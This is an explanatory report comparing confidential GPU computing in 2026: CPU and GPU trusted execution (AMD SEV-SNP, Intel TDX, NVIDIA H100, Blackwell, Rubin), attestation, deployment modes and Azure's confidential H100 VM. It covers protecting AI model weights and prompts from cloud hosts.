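# Confidential GPU computing in commercial clouds: Azure, Google Cloud and AWS compared in 2026

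## What does confidential computing protect, and from whom?

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data and programs from the owner of a computer while the computer is working on them. It matters most in the cloud, where customers run software on machines that belong to someone else. Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out machines with some form of it. AMD and Intel build the protection into their server processors, and NVIDIA has extended it to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models.

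Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use sits in memory while a program works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary processor can only add or compare numbers that are unencrypted. A hospital can encrypt its patient records on disk and in transit, but each record is still decrypted in memory when a program opens it.

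Confidential computing is usually defined as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Microsoft, a founding member, uses the same definition for Azure.

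In the Consortium's definition, "hardware-based" rules out environments whose security rests on software alone, and "attested" means that the environment can prove to an outsider what it is running. The Consortium added "attested" in November 2022; the earlier definition required only that the environment be hardware-based. The definition does not require encryption, and the protected processor can be a GPU or a network card as well as a CPU.

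### Why an ordinary virtual machine is open to its host

Cloud providers usually use a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical server into virtual machines (VMs), which behave like separate computers with their own operating systems. The hypervisor sets when each VM runs and which memory it gets, and on an ordinary server it can also read and write everything in that memory. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can therefore copy a customer's memory to a file and search it for passwords without having to break any encryption.

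Providers respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that these controls are administrative and leave the machine itself as open as before. Data can also leak by accident. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology, describes risks such as a bug in the provider's software or an errant crash dump, and the customer may never find out.

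A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, it gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside it, or change its code. Outsiders include the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the infrastructure owner.

Some TEEs, such as Intel's older SGX, enclose a single program. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE, so customers can usually move existing software into it without rewriting it. But as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference*, this puts the VM's entire operating system inside the boundary, and the customer has to trust all of it. This enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the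 protection to hold. The hypervisor is not part of it, although it still schedules the VM and can switch it off.

### How AMD and Intel protect a VM

AMD developed its current design in stages. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, encrypted each VM's memory. A 2017 extension encrypted the processor registers, which hold the values the processor is currently using. SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) then added protection against tampering (AMD, 2020), and processors with this feature began shipping in early 2021.

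The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, generates a random encryption key for each VM and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit between the main processor and the memory chips. The controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor package and decrypts it when it returns. The hypervisor never has the key, so it gets ciphertext when it reads the VM's memory.

Encryption alone doesn't fully protect a VM's memory from tampering, because the hypervisor still controls which physical page each of the VM's addresses maps to. Without reading the data, it could replace a page with an older copy, which the VM would decrypt and treat as current. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records which VM owns each 4-kilobyte page and at which address the page belongs. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to any page a VM owns.

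Swapping in a different page fails too. To assign a new page to the VM, the hypervisor has to register it in the table, and the hardware then marks the page as not yet accepted. The VM's next access to that address triggers an error. The VM's operating system has already accepted that address, so a second request for acceptance can only mean that someone changed the underlying memory, and the VM should shut down. The resulting guarantee, according to AMD, is that a VM reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote or gets an error.

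Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) reach a similar result but rely mostly on the TDX module, which is software that Intel writes and signs. The module runs on the main processor, in a special mode and in memory that no other software can access. The hypervisor has to go through the module to create a protected VM or change its private memory, and the module blocks any attempt to map one page into two VMs. In the design that Intel's white paper describes, the memory hardware also attaches a 28-bit check code and an ownership bit to each small block of memory. If someone alters the block, the check fails and the VM stops.

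Both designs need a signing key that the host cannot reach, so that the machine can prove what it is. AMD derives the key from secrets fused into each chip at the factory and the version numbers of the current firmware. A new firmware version therefore produces a new key, so old firmware cannot be presented as new. On an Intel machine, the module gathers the evidence, and a separate Intel program called the quoting enclave signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.

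| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the VM's memory key | AMD Secure Processor | TDX module, using keys the CPU generates |
| Defence against tampering | Ownership table; the VM must accept each page | Page tracking by the module; check code and ownership bit in memory |
| Who signs the proof | AMD Secure Processor | Quoting enclave |
| Vendor code the customer must trust | Secure Processor firmware, CPU microcode | TDX module and its loader, quoting enclave, CPU microcode |

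Intel publishes the source code of the module and its loader, so outsiders can inspect it. With either vendor, though, the customer relies on one company's manufacturing, firmware and key management. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

Confidential computing does not trust the cloud provider to operate the hypervisor, but it does trust the provider to secure the building. AMD puts tampering with the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, and Intel offers no defence against someone who physically replays old memory contents. The Confidential Computing Consortium has a somewhat broader stated scope, which includes monitoring of the bus as a basic physical attack, though it concedes that chips differ. Researchers have since exploited this gap in physical protection in practical attacks. Intel's documentation of December 2025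 describes a partial remedy, a signed endorsement that lets a remote party see who physically controls a machine.

### How a customer checks: attestation

These protections help customers only if they can tell that the protections are on, because a dishonest host could run the VM unencrypted and claim otherwise. Attestation lets customers check, and it normally ends with the release of a key. The hospital in the earlier example wants a cloud VM to open an encrypted disk of patient records, and it keeps the disk's key on its own server.

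The work begins at build time. The hospital's engineers prepare the VM's starting image and compute its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that serves as the reference value. Under SEV-SNP the fingerprint accumulates page by page:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. It turns any input into a short value, called a digest, that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different input. Every step includes the previous digest, so changing one byte or the order of the pages changes the final digest. The build also has to be reproducible to the byte, because even a different timestamp in a file would prevent a match.

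At run time, the provider starts the VM, and the Secure Processor computes the same chain over what the provider actually loaded. The starting image is unencrypted, so it should hold no secrets. Once running, the VM creates a new pair of encryption keys and requests a signed report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the VM chooses. Those bytes usually hold a hash that ties the report to the VM's public key and to a random number from the hospital, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

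A verifier, here the hospital's key server, then follows the certificates from the report's signature back to AMD. A valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, so the verifier must also compare the measurement with the reference value, confirm that debugging is off, reject outdated firmware and check the 64 bytes. If every check passes, the key server encrypts the disk key with the VM's public key and sends it, so that the attested VM can decrypt the disk but the host cannot.

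The steps on Intel machines are much the same. On either kind of machine, one party can check the evidence for another that relies on the result, and some customers leave the checking to a service run by the cloud provider itself.

A measurement identifies software but is not evidence of its quality. If the hospital's image contains a backdoor, the report will match the backdoored image. The measurement also describes the VM only as it started, so it won't show a later break-in. According to Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, the SEV-SNP launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the code that starts the VM, unless the set-up adds hashes of the operating system's kernel and boot files. TDX has four additional registers in which the VM can record what it loads later.

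### Three parties a customer may want to keep out

These designs aim most directly to keep out the cloud provider, but in practice they do so incompletely. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential VMs of Azure, AWS and Google Cloud in March 2025 and found that each provider still supplied or handled software inside the protected boundary that customers could not fully verify. Azure's and Google's firmware was closed source. AWS published its firmware, but customers could not attest the operating system without relying on AWS. They conclude that these gaps defeat the purpose of confidential computing.

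That seems too strong. A provider in this position can no longer dump a VM's memory directly. It would have to plant hostile code inside the boundary, which takes more effort and leaves a trace if the measurement covers that code. But a customer who cannot inspect the code cannot tell a hostile version from a harmless one, so some trust in the provider remains. AWS also sells isolation built on hardware it designed, and in that case the hardware maker and the provider are the same company.

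Other tenants are an easier case. An ordinary hypervisor already keeps customers apart, but one of them could exploit a flaw in the hypervisor and take control of it. On a machine with SEV-SNP, that attacker still cannot read the other VMs' private memory. Tenants may also be partners who distrust one another, such as banks that pool data to detect money laundering or drug companies that collaborate on research. They may accept the cloud provider as neutral and want protection mainly from each other.

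The company operating the service is the hardest to exclude, and customers can easily overlook it. For example, a start-up might rent a confidential VM and offer lawyers a chatbot. The hardware keeps the cloud provider's administrators out of the VM, but not the start-up's engineers, who wrote the software inside and may be able to log in. To exclude them, the lawyers, or software acting for them, must check the attestation to confirm that the VM is running a program that someone independent has examined and found to have no way of passing prompts to staff. Intel's design lets a user of the service, as well as its owner, act as the relying party that makes this check. Even then, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a data owner must trust at least two parties, the one responsible for the code in the TEE and the hardware manufacturer. Open source code helps, though the Consortium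 considers community review a much weaker assurance than a dedicated audit.

### What an AI model leaves in memory

A language model answers a prompt by doing arithmetic on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Weights and prompts therefore sit in memory as plaintext while the model runs, as does training data during training. The weights can be small enough to copy quickly. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 that takes up about 16 gigabytes. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning a large model at tens of millions of dollars. The prompts may contain medical histories or legal files.

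Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid the exposure altogether. Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times, which rule it out for language models, and they regard TEEs as the only practical protection at present. Most large models run on GPUs, however, and SEV-SNP by itself treats every attached device as untrusted. A confidential VM with an ordinary GPU would have to pass the weights and prompts through memory the hypervisor can read, so the GPU needs its own protection.

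## How is an NVIDIA GPU brought inside a confidential virtual machine?

A server GPU is a separate device with its own processors and memory. It usually connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard link for add-in cards, and uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's main memory without going through the CPU. In a confidential VM, the CPU hardware blocks devices from the VM's private memory, so the GPU cannot fetch its input from there by DMA.

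Disks and network cards face the same block, but they have an easy workaround. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the VM encrypts the data in software and copies the ciphertext into memory it shares with the host, where the device can pick it up. A disk can store ciphertext without decrypting it, but a GPU has to compute on plaintext. The GPU therefore needs a key the host lacks and memory the host cannot read, and the VM needs proof that it is connected to such a GPU and not to an imitation.

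NVIDIA publishes overviews of its design but keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, worked out much of the design by intercepting the traffic of NVIDIA's drivers on a server with H100 GPUs and comparing the results with the company's patents, so parts of their account are inference.

### From the A100 to the H100

Academic designs came first. Graviton, proposed in 2018, changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but it could only be tested by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary.

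NVIDIA's own first attempt at confidential computing, on the Ampere generation of GPUs (which includes the A100), adapted a form of copy protection for films. NVIDIA GPUs could already hold decrypted video frames in a protected region of memory, from which only the display hardware could send them on. In the Ampere design, only a security processor could move data out of the protected region, after encrypting it. Any other part of the GPU that tried to write outside the region triggered a fault.

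Ampere Protected Memory kept data secret but not program code, and it protected neither from tampering. Microsoft offered it on Azure only as a private preview.

The H100, from the next generation, Hopper, was the first GPU with full confidential computing. Early access opened in July 2023 and general access in April 2024, according to the dates in *Confidential Compute*, NVIDIA's index of posts.

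### Starting the H100 in confidential mode

An H100 has three confidential-computing settings: off, on, and a developer setting that imitates confidential mode with the protections disabled so that programmers can look for bottlenecks. The host chooses the setting, which takes effect at the next reset. Although the design is meant to exclude the host, this control does not let it pass off an unprotected GPU as a protected one, because the GPU's attestation report shows which setting is active. The host can still leave protection off.

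According to NVIDIA, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and internal state after a reset, so nothing from an earlier tenant remains. It then sets up a firewall before opening the PCIe link.

The GPU also checks its own firmware as it starts. A small processor on the chip begins from fixed code and verifies the firmware it will run. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, then supplies the firmware for a second processor, the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The driver places this firmware in memory that the host can alter, but the first processor verifies NVIDIA's signature before it lets the firmware run, so an altered copy would fail the check. A third processor, called SEC2, decrypts and checks incoming commands. Gu and colleagues could not establish exactly how SEC2 starts, because the handover happens inside the chip.

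On an ordinary server, the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through address windows on the PCIe link. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks this access to most of the registers and to all of the compute protected region, which makes up most of the GPU's memory.

Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by acting as a hostile host. They read all 16 megabytes of the register window in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 positions still gave a value. The host needs some registers to manage the hardware, but NVIDIA does not document what these 1,042 do. The researchers call on NVIDIA to explain why they remain readable.

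The H100 also stops a computing core from reaching any other memory once the core has accessed the protected region. The copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU, can write outside the region, but any data they move out of it is encrypted. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore cannot copy an unencrypted prompt to where the host could read it. Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing.

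### The identity key and the secure session

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. During start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. The signing key on AMD's processors similarly depends on the firmware.

Next, the driver in the VM and the GPU System Processor open a secure session using SPDM, an industry protocol by which components authenticate each other and agree on keys. The messages pass through the host, but the host cannot work out the resulting master secret. From this secret, the two sides derive 44 keys:

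- Six protect control messages, memory transfers and error reports exchanged with the GPU System Processor.
- Six protect commands and data sent to SEC2.
- Thirty-two belong to the eight copy engines, with separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and the operating system.

Each channel to a copy engine also keeps a counter that advances with every message. If the host records an encrypted message and sends it again, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it.

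In full confidential mode, the driver still accepts no programs until a "ready" flag is set. The attestation software normally sets this flag after checking the GPU's report, but users can also set it by hand (NVIDIA release notes, 2025). A VM's owner can therefore skip the check, so an outsider who depends on the service should ask for the attestation evidence rather than treat a running GPU as proof that it passed.

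### The bounce buffer

Data crosses between the VM and the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the VM shares with the host. To send a block of model weights to an H100:

1. The NVIDIA software in the VM encrypts the block with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a tag for detecting changes.
2. It writes the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by DMA.
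4. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the block into the GPU's protected region.
5. The GPU's cores compute on the plaintext.

Results return by the same route, but the copy engine encrypts them and the VM decrypts them. GPU programs and the commands that launch them also need protection in transit, because a host that altered them could change the calculation.

The software that handles most of this traffic is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues infer its behaviour partly from the encryption functions and keys it uses. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide stronger evidence from a newer GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They moved 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) from a B200 to its VM and recorded every call to the decryption function. They counted 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB, or about 517 kilobytes per call, which matches the size of the bounce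 buffer. So the data crosses the link as ciphertext, at least in bulk transfers.

The host can still see when transfers happen. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its control messages but leaves most of their metadata readable.

NVIDIA advertises that existing programs run without changes, and this seems to be true for most AI software. The exceptions follow largely from the ban on direct access. Programs cannot register part of the VM's private memory for the GPU to read. They also cannot use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write directly into GPU memory and which large clusters use to connect servers. The August 2025 release also lacked some profiling and graphics features. Confidential mode is slower partly because the CPU has to encrypt and decrypt data.

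### Why the H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory. The firewall keeps out software on the host, but someone who tapped the wires between the memory and the processor could read weights and prompts in plaintext.

NVIDIA accepts unencrypted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the H100 because the memory is in the same sealed package as the processor. A server's main memory, by contrast, is on removable modules, and an attacker can record its traffic by placing a device called an interposer between a module and its socket. NVIDIA considers HBM secure against "everyday physical attack tools". To reach it, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which, according to Gu and colleagues, would carry a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU read it at full speed.

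This is a judgement about how much effort an attacker will make, and it is weaker than the guarantee for the VM's main memory, which the CPU does encrypt. It seems reasonable against a dishonest data-centre technician, but less so against a state laboratory with spare GPUs.

By the same reasoning, NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic on the RTX PRO 6000, a newer GPU whose memory chips sit outside the processor package. Sources disagree on whether its newer data-centre GPUs also do this. Chrapek and colleagues state that the Blackwell generation adds HBM encryption, but the August 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000, not for the B200. Customers who need encrypted HBM should confirm support with NVIDIA first.

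### One prompt, from a doctor's laptop to the GPU and back

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example runs a language model in a confidential VM with an H100, and a doctor wants to ask it about a patient. Before the doctor types anything, software on the doctor's laptop or the hospital's own server checks the attestation evidence and obtains a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the VM.

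| Where the prompt is | Its form |
|---|---|
| Doctor's laptop | Plaintext |
| Internet, provider's network, host's network card | Ciphertext that only the VM can decrypt |
| VM's private memory | Plaintext for software in the VM; ciphertext on the memory modules |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Ciphertext under a GPU session key |
| GPU memory and cores | Plaintext, behind the GPU's firewall |
| PCIe link and bounce buffer, with the answer | Ciphertext under a different session key |
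| VM's private memory, with the answer | Plaintext for software in the VM; ciphertext on the memory modules |
| Provider's network and internet, with the answer | Ciphertext that only the laptop can decrypt |
| Doctor's laptop, with the answer | Plaintext |

Outside the laptop, the prompt is readable only to software in the VM and inside the GPU. When the driver frees the GPU memory that held the prompt, it sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite that memory. The GPU also wipes everything when it resets at the end of the session.

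The second row depends on how the hospital sets up its service. Many websites decrypt traffic at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over several servers. If the cloud provider runs the load balancer that decrypts the prompt, the provider can read the prompt before it reaches the confidential VM. To prevent this, the encrypted connection has to end inside the VM.

The software in the VM can also expose the prompt by writing it to a log file or sending it to another service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore lists logging rules and permitted network paths among the things the parties should agree on beforehand, along with software builds and the conditions for releasing keys.

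### Why the CPU and the GPU both need attestation

The CPU's attestation report covers the VM and the GPU's report covers the GPU, but neither covers both. Either report can therefore be genuine while the part it doesn't cover is unprotected.

If the hospital checked only the CPU, a dishonest host could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off. The VM would still pass the check and, unless its own software refused the GPU, would send the patient's data into memory that the host can read. Checking only the GPU would let the host attach a real confidential GPU to an ordinary VM and read the prompt and session keys there. Gu and colleagues point out that a compromised VM undermines the GPU's protection as well, because the VM holds all the data before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU.

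Checking a GPU report takes several steps:

1. The verifier collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute another.
2. It asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It obtains the report and checks its signature.
4. It compares the report's measurements, of which there can be up to 64, with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.

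The verifier can be a program in the VM or an outside service. NVIDIA recommends its own Remote Attestation Service. It also offers local checking for sites without an internet connection, but warns that local data on revoked certificates can be out of date.

NVIDIA has more influence over this check than AMD or Intel has over the check of a VM. The hospital can compute the reference value for a VM image it built itself. It has to accept NVIDIA's values for the GPU because the firmware is mostly closed. NVIDIA also makes the chip, signs the firmware and, if the hospital uses its service, decides whether the GPU's measurements match the values it published.

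Two valid reports are not enough if they come from different machines. A host could forward a report from a real confidential GPU elsewhere in the data centre while the VM uses an unprotected one. To prevent this, software in the VM should fetch the GPU's report over the same secure session it will use for data, which ensures the report comes from the GPU at the other end. The VM can then put a hash of the GPU's report into the free bytes of its own CPU report and send both reports to the hospital's key server.

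This link depends on software in the VM that the hospital can verify. If the CPU's measurement covers only the virtual firmware, which Eisoldt and colleagues found is typical for SEV-SNP, it gives no assurance about the driver or the program that fetched the GPU's report. The hospital needs a measurement that also covers the operating system, the driver and that program.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a July 2026 post, describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements and lets secrets into the VM only after both pass. The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay each prompt.

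### What Blackwell and Rubin change

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the largest models. Companies split these models across several GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, often through switch chips called NVSwitches. The first confidential mode, however, allowed only one GPU per VM.

In April 2025, NVIDIA announced Protected PCIe for Hopper servers, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs and four switches of a server to one confidential VM. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The VM still encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPUs, but the GPUs send data to one another in plaintext because encryption would slow them down. Anyone who can tap the NVLink connections or the switches could read that traffic.

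Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, closes this gap with encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still limited a confidential VM to one B200. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed B200 and B300 servers as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid had run large models on such a server in tests published that June. However, the switches could no longer send the same data to several GPUs at once, so programs that relied on this had to use another method.

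Blackwell's other planned improvement is direct encrypted input and output, usually called trusted I/O, which would replace the bounce buffer. It needs new features in the CPU as well as the GPU. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues describe how it should work:

1. A trusted component on the CPU side contacts its counterpart in the GPU and checks the GPU's identity and measurements.
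2. It passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. If the VM accepts, the hardware that controls device access to memory opens the VM's private memory to that GPU.
4. The hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic between them.

The GPU could then use DMA much as it does on an ordinary machine, and the CPU would no longer have to encrypt each block in software. This would also remove a source of mistakes, because with a bounce buffer NVIDIA's programmers must decide whether and how to protect each kind of data, and they may overlook something.

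Trusted I/O was not yet in normal use in mid-2026. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver version 590 supported only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow. In June, Asad and Grunseid were still measuring bounce-buffer transfers on a B200 with the newer driver 595. Direct access on a Blackwell machine therefore depends on the software as well as the chip.

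Rubin, the next generation, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. Its main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was announced at the CES trade show in January 2026 and combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes the whole system as one security domain, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the CPUs and GPUs. Encryption matters more in a rack than in a sealed chip package because the connections run between separate trays and are easier to reach.

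The 72-GPU Blackwell racks that were already available use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, the predecessor to Vera. NVIDIA's comparison of the two CPUs lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but not on Grace, so a Grace machine cannot run a confidential VM for the GPUs to join.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU side | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX | NVIDIA Vera |
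| Data between CPU and GPU | Bounce buffer | Bounce buffer as of June 2026; trusted I/O planned | Encrypted link |
| Data between GPUs | Plaintext over NVLink | Encrypted NVLink | Encrypted NVLink |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

The Rubin column shows NVIDIA's announced design. Rubin also comes in smaller eight-GPU systems with x86 processors, the type that AMD and Intel make.

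### Three ways to deploy it, and who is trusted in each

As of late 2026, NVIDIA offers confidential computing in three forms: confidential virtual machines, confidential containers and confidential bare metal. They differ mainly in who runs the software underneath the workload.

The confidential VM is the form described so far, in which the customer supplies the VM image and the cloud provider runs the host.

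Confidential containers are for companies that use Kubernetes, which distributes software over many machines. Kubernetes runs applications in containers, which package each application with the files it needs, and groups the containers into pods. Containers on one machine normally share its operating system, so whoever administers the machine can read what is in them. Confidential containers give each pod its own small VM, protected like any other confidential VM and with access to a confidential GPU. The software downloads the encrypted container images and models straight into protected memory, and a key broker releases the decryption key only after attestation. In a March 2026 post, NVIDIA places the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider outside the trust boundary. The host still sends requests into the pod, so the design also needs policies that limit what those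 requests can do.

Confidential bare metal is the newest mode. The customer rents a whole server and runs its own software directly on it, without a hypervisor from the cloud provider. NVIDIA launched the mode on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Jiemian News (*英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). It is meant for developers of leading AI models who want to run them on other companies' hardware while keeping control of the software. The hardware isolates the workload and supplies attestation, and the model developer operates and verifies the machine.

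NVIDIA draws the trust boundary differently here, placing the infrastructure owner outside it but stating that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted".

| Mode | Who runs the host software | Kept out | Still trusted, besides the chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM | Cloud provider | Host software and the provider's administrators | Everything in the customer's VM and those who control it |
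| Confidential containers | Cloud provider or whoever runs the cluster | Host operating system, hypervisor and cloud provider | Software in the pod and its small VM |
| Confidential bare metal | The tenant | Owner of the infrastructure | The tenant's host software and administrators |

The launch also extended support to the 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks. Because Grace cannot run confidential VMs, this support probably uses the bare-metal mode, in which no VM has to be shielded from its host. Customers who want to keep host administrators away from their data should ask which mode they would get on these racks.

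The right mode depends on whose secrets need protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* divides the parties to an AI service into the model owner, the data owner and the provider of the computers. Bare metal suits a model owner worried about the provider. If an AI company runs its model on bare metal in a rented data centre, the provider should be unable to copy the weights. A hospital that sends prompts to the model is also protected from the provider, but not from the AI company, whose administrators control the host.

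A confidential VM can protect a model from the owner of the data it processes, and the data from the model's owner. In an NVIDIA reference design from June 2026, the model's owner delivers encrypted weights to a machine in the customer's environment. A key service checks the attestation evidence and releases the key into the VM, where the model runs. The hospital could then use the model without being able to copy it, and its prompts would stay in its own environment, where the model's owner could not see them. Both sides would first have to agree on exactly which software may run in the VM, because that software handles the weights and the patient records in plaintext.

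## Which confidential GPU machines does Azure offer?

Azure sells one confidential GPU machine, a VM with a single H100, in one size. Microsoft's March 2026 documentation listed no others, and this still appeared to be the only one on general sale in early December 2026. Azure also rents newer NVIDIA GPUs, but apparently not in confidential mode. Microsoft previewed a confidential system built on Rubin in November 2026.

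### The NCCads H100 v5

Azure's confidential GPU series is the NCCads H100 v5, which comes in one size, Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5. In that name, NC is Azure's ordinary family of GPU machines and the second C marks the confidential version. The 40 is the number of virtual processors (vCPUs), and the letters a, d and s indicate an AMD chip, a local disk and support for Azure's faster Premium Storage.

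| Part | Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5 |
|---|---|
| CPU | 40 vCPUs on a fourth-generation AMD EPYC ("Genoa") with SEV-SNP |
| Main memory | 320 GiB |
| GPU | One NVIDIA H100 NVL with 94 GB |
| Local disk | 800 GiB |
| Remote disks | Up to 8, with 100,000 operations and 3,000 megabytes per second |
| Network | Up to 40 gigabits per second |

The H100 NVL has 94 gigabytes of memory, more than the 80-gigabyte version, but that still limits which models the machine can run. At two bytes per weight, a model with 47 billion weights fills the GPU and leaves no room for working data. At one byte per weight, a 70-billion-weight model fits and leaves about 24 gigabytes. At launch, Microsoft recommended the machine for small and medium-sized models, such as Whisper for speech, Stable Diffusion for images and Llama 2 for text.

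The machine also lacks several features that customers may know from other Azure VMs, according to Microsoft's specification and deployment guide:

- live migration, which moves a running VM to another server without stopping it
- memory-preserving updates, which pause a VM during maintenance and keep its memory intact
- accelerated networking, which connects a VM to the network card without passing through the host's software
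- nested virtualization, which lets a VM run other VMs inside it
- resizing to a different VM size

Without the first two, server maintenance can force the VM to restart, and the customer then has to attest it again and reload the model. Microsoft leaves backup and failover to the customer, so a hospital that needs its model around the clock should plan for at least two machines.

The missing network feature probably follows from the rule that devices cannot reach a confidential VM's private memory. At 40 gigabits (5 gigabytes) per second, the network is far too slow to split one large model across several of these VMs the way NVLink allows within a server. Customers can still run a separate copy of a smaller model on each VM.

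Confidential containers put each Kubernetes pod in its own small VM. Customers cannot create such VMs inside this one because it lacks nested virtualization. Their pods would share a single protected VM, and whoever administers that VM could read all of them.

### From private preview to general sale

Azure first tried confidential GPU computing with the A100. Microsoft invited customers to sign up for a private preview of machines with Ampere Protected Memory. Each GPU in these machines already had a factory-issued identity and could attest to its state.

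Microsoft followed with the H100 on 15 November 2023, when it opened sign-ups for the NCC H100 v5 (*Preview*, 2023). The machine became generally available on 24 September 2024. The launch regions were East US2 and West Europe (Hande, *General Availability*, 2024).

Microsoft's March 2026 documentation has no fixed list of regions and instead refers customers to Azure's page of products by region and to a command that lists locations and availability zones. The command as printed will probably miss this machine, because it searches for size names containing "dc" and "NCC40ads" does not contain that string. Customers can search for the full size name instead. East US2 and West Europe are therefore the safe starting points for a customer planning in December 2026, but a hospital whose data must stay in another country needs to check that the machine is available there before designing a system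 around it.

### Launching the machine

The hospital from the earlier example would first request quota, the number of processor cores Azure lets a customer use. A free account doesn't include enough for this machine. Microsoft warns that quota is a credit limit and doesn't guarantee capacity, so the hospital could get approval and still find no machine available.

Next the hospital chooses an operating-system image. In March 2026 Microsoft listed only Ubuntu 22.04 LTS for confidential GPU machines. The hospital can also turn on confidential encryption of the operating-system disk, which ties the disk's key to the VM so that the host cannot decrypt a copy of the disk.

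The hospital then installs NVIDIA's driver. The driver version affects security as well as speed, because the GPU's verifier compares measurements with reference values for specific driver and firmware versions. Hande tested the machine at launch with driver 550.90.07 and a specific version of the GPU's start-up firmware. If the driver updates itself, the GPU check could fail until the verifier has the matching values, so the hospital should update the driver and those values together.

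Azure's host, not the hospital, switches on confidential mode before the VM starts. Inside the VM, NVIDIA's command-line tool shows whether the mode is on. This helps with troubleshooting but doesn't replace the GPU's signed report.

### Verifying it and releasing a key

Verification on Azure differs from the basic SEV-SNP sequence because Microsoft places its own software, called a paravisor, between AMD's hardware and the customer's operating system. The paravisor runs inside the confidential VM with more privileges than the operating system. It lets ordinary operating systems run with few changes and supplies a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that PCs use to record what they load at start-up.

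When the VM starts, the paravisor gets the AMD report, with a hash covering the virtual TPM's public key in the report's free bytes. AMD's signature on the report then authenticates both the starting firmware and that key. The virtual TPM uses the matching private key to sign a record of what loaded afterwards, including the boot loader and the kernel.

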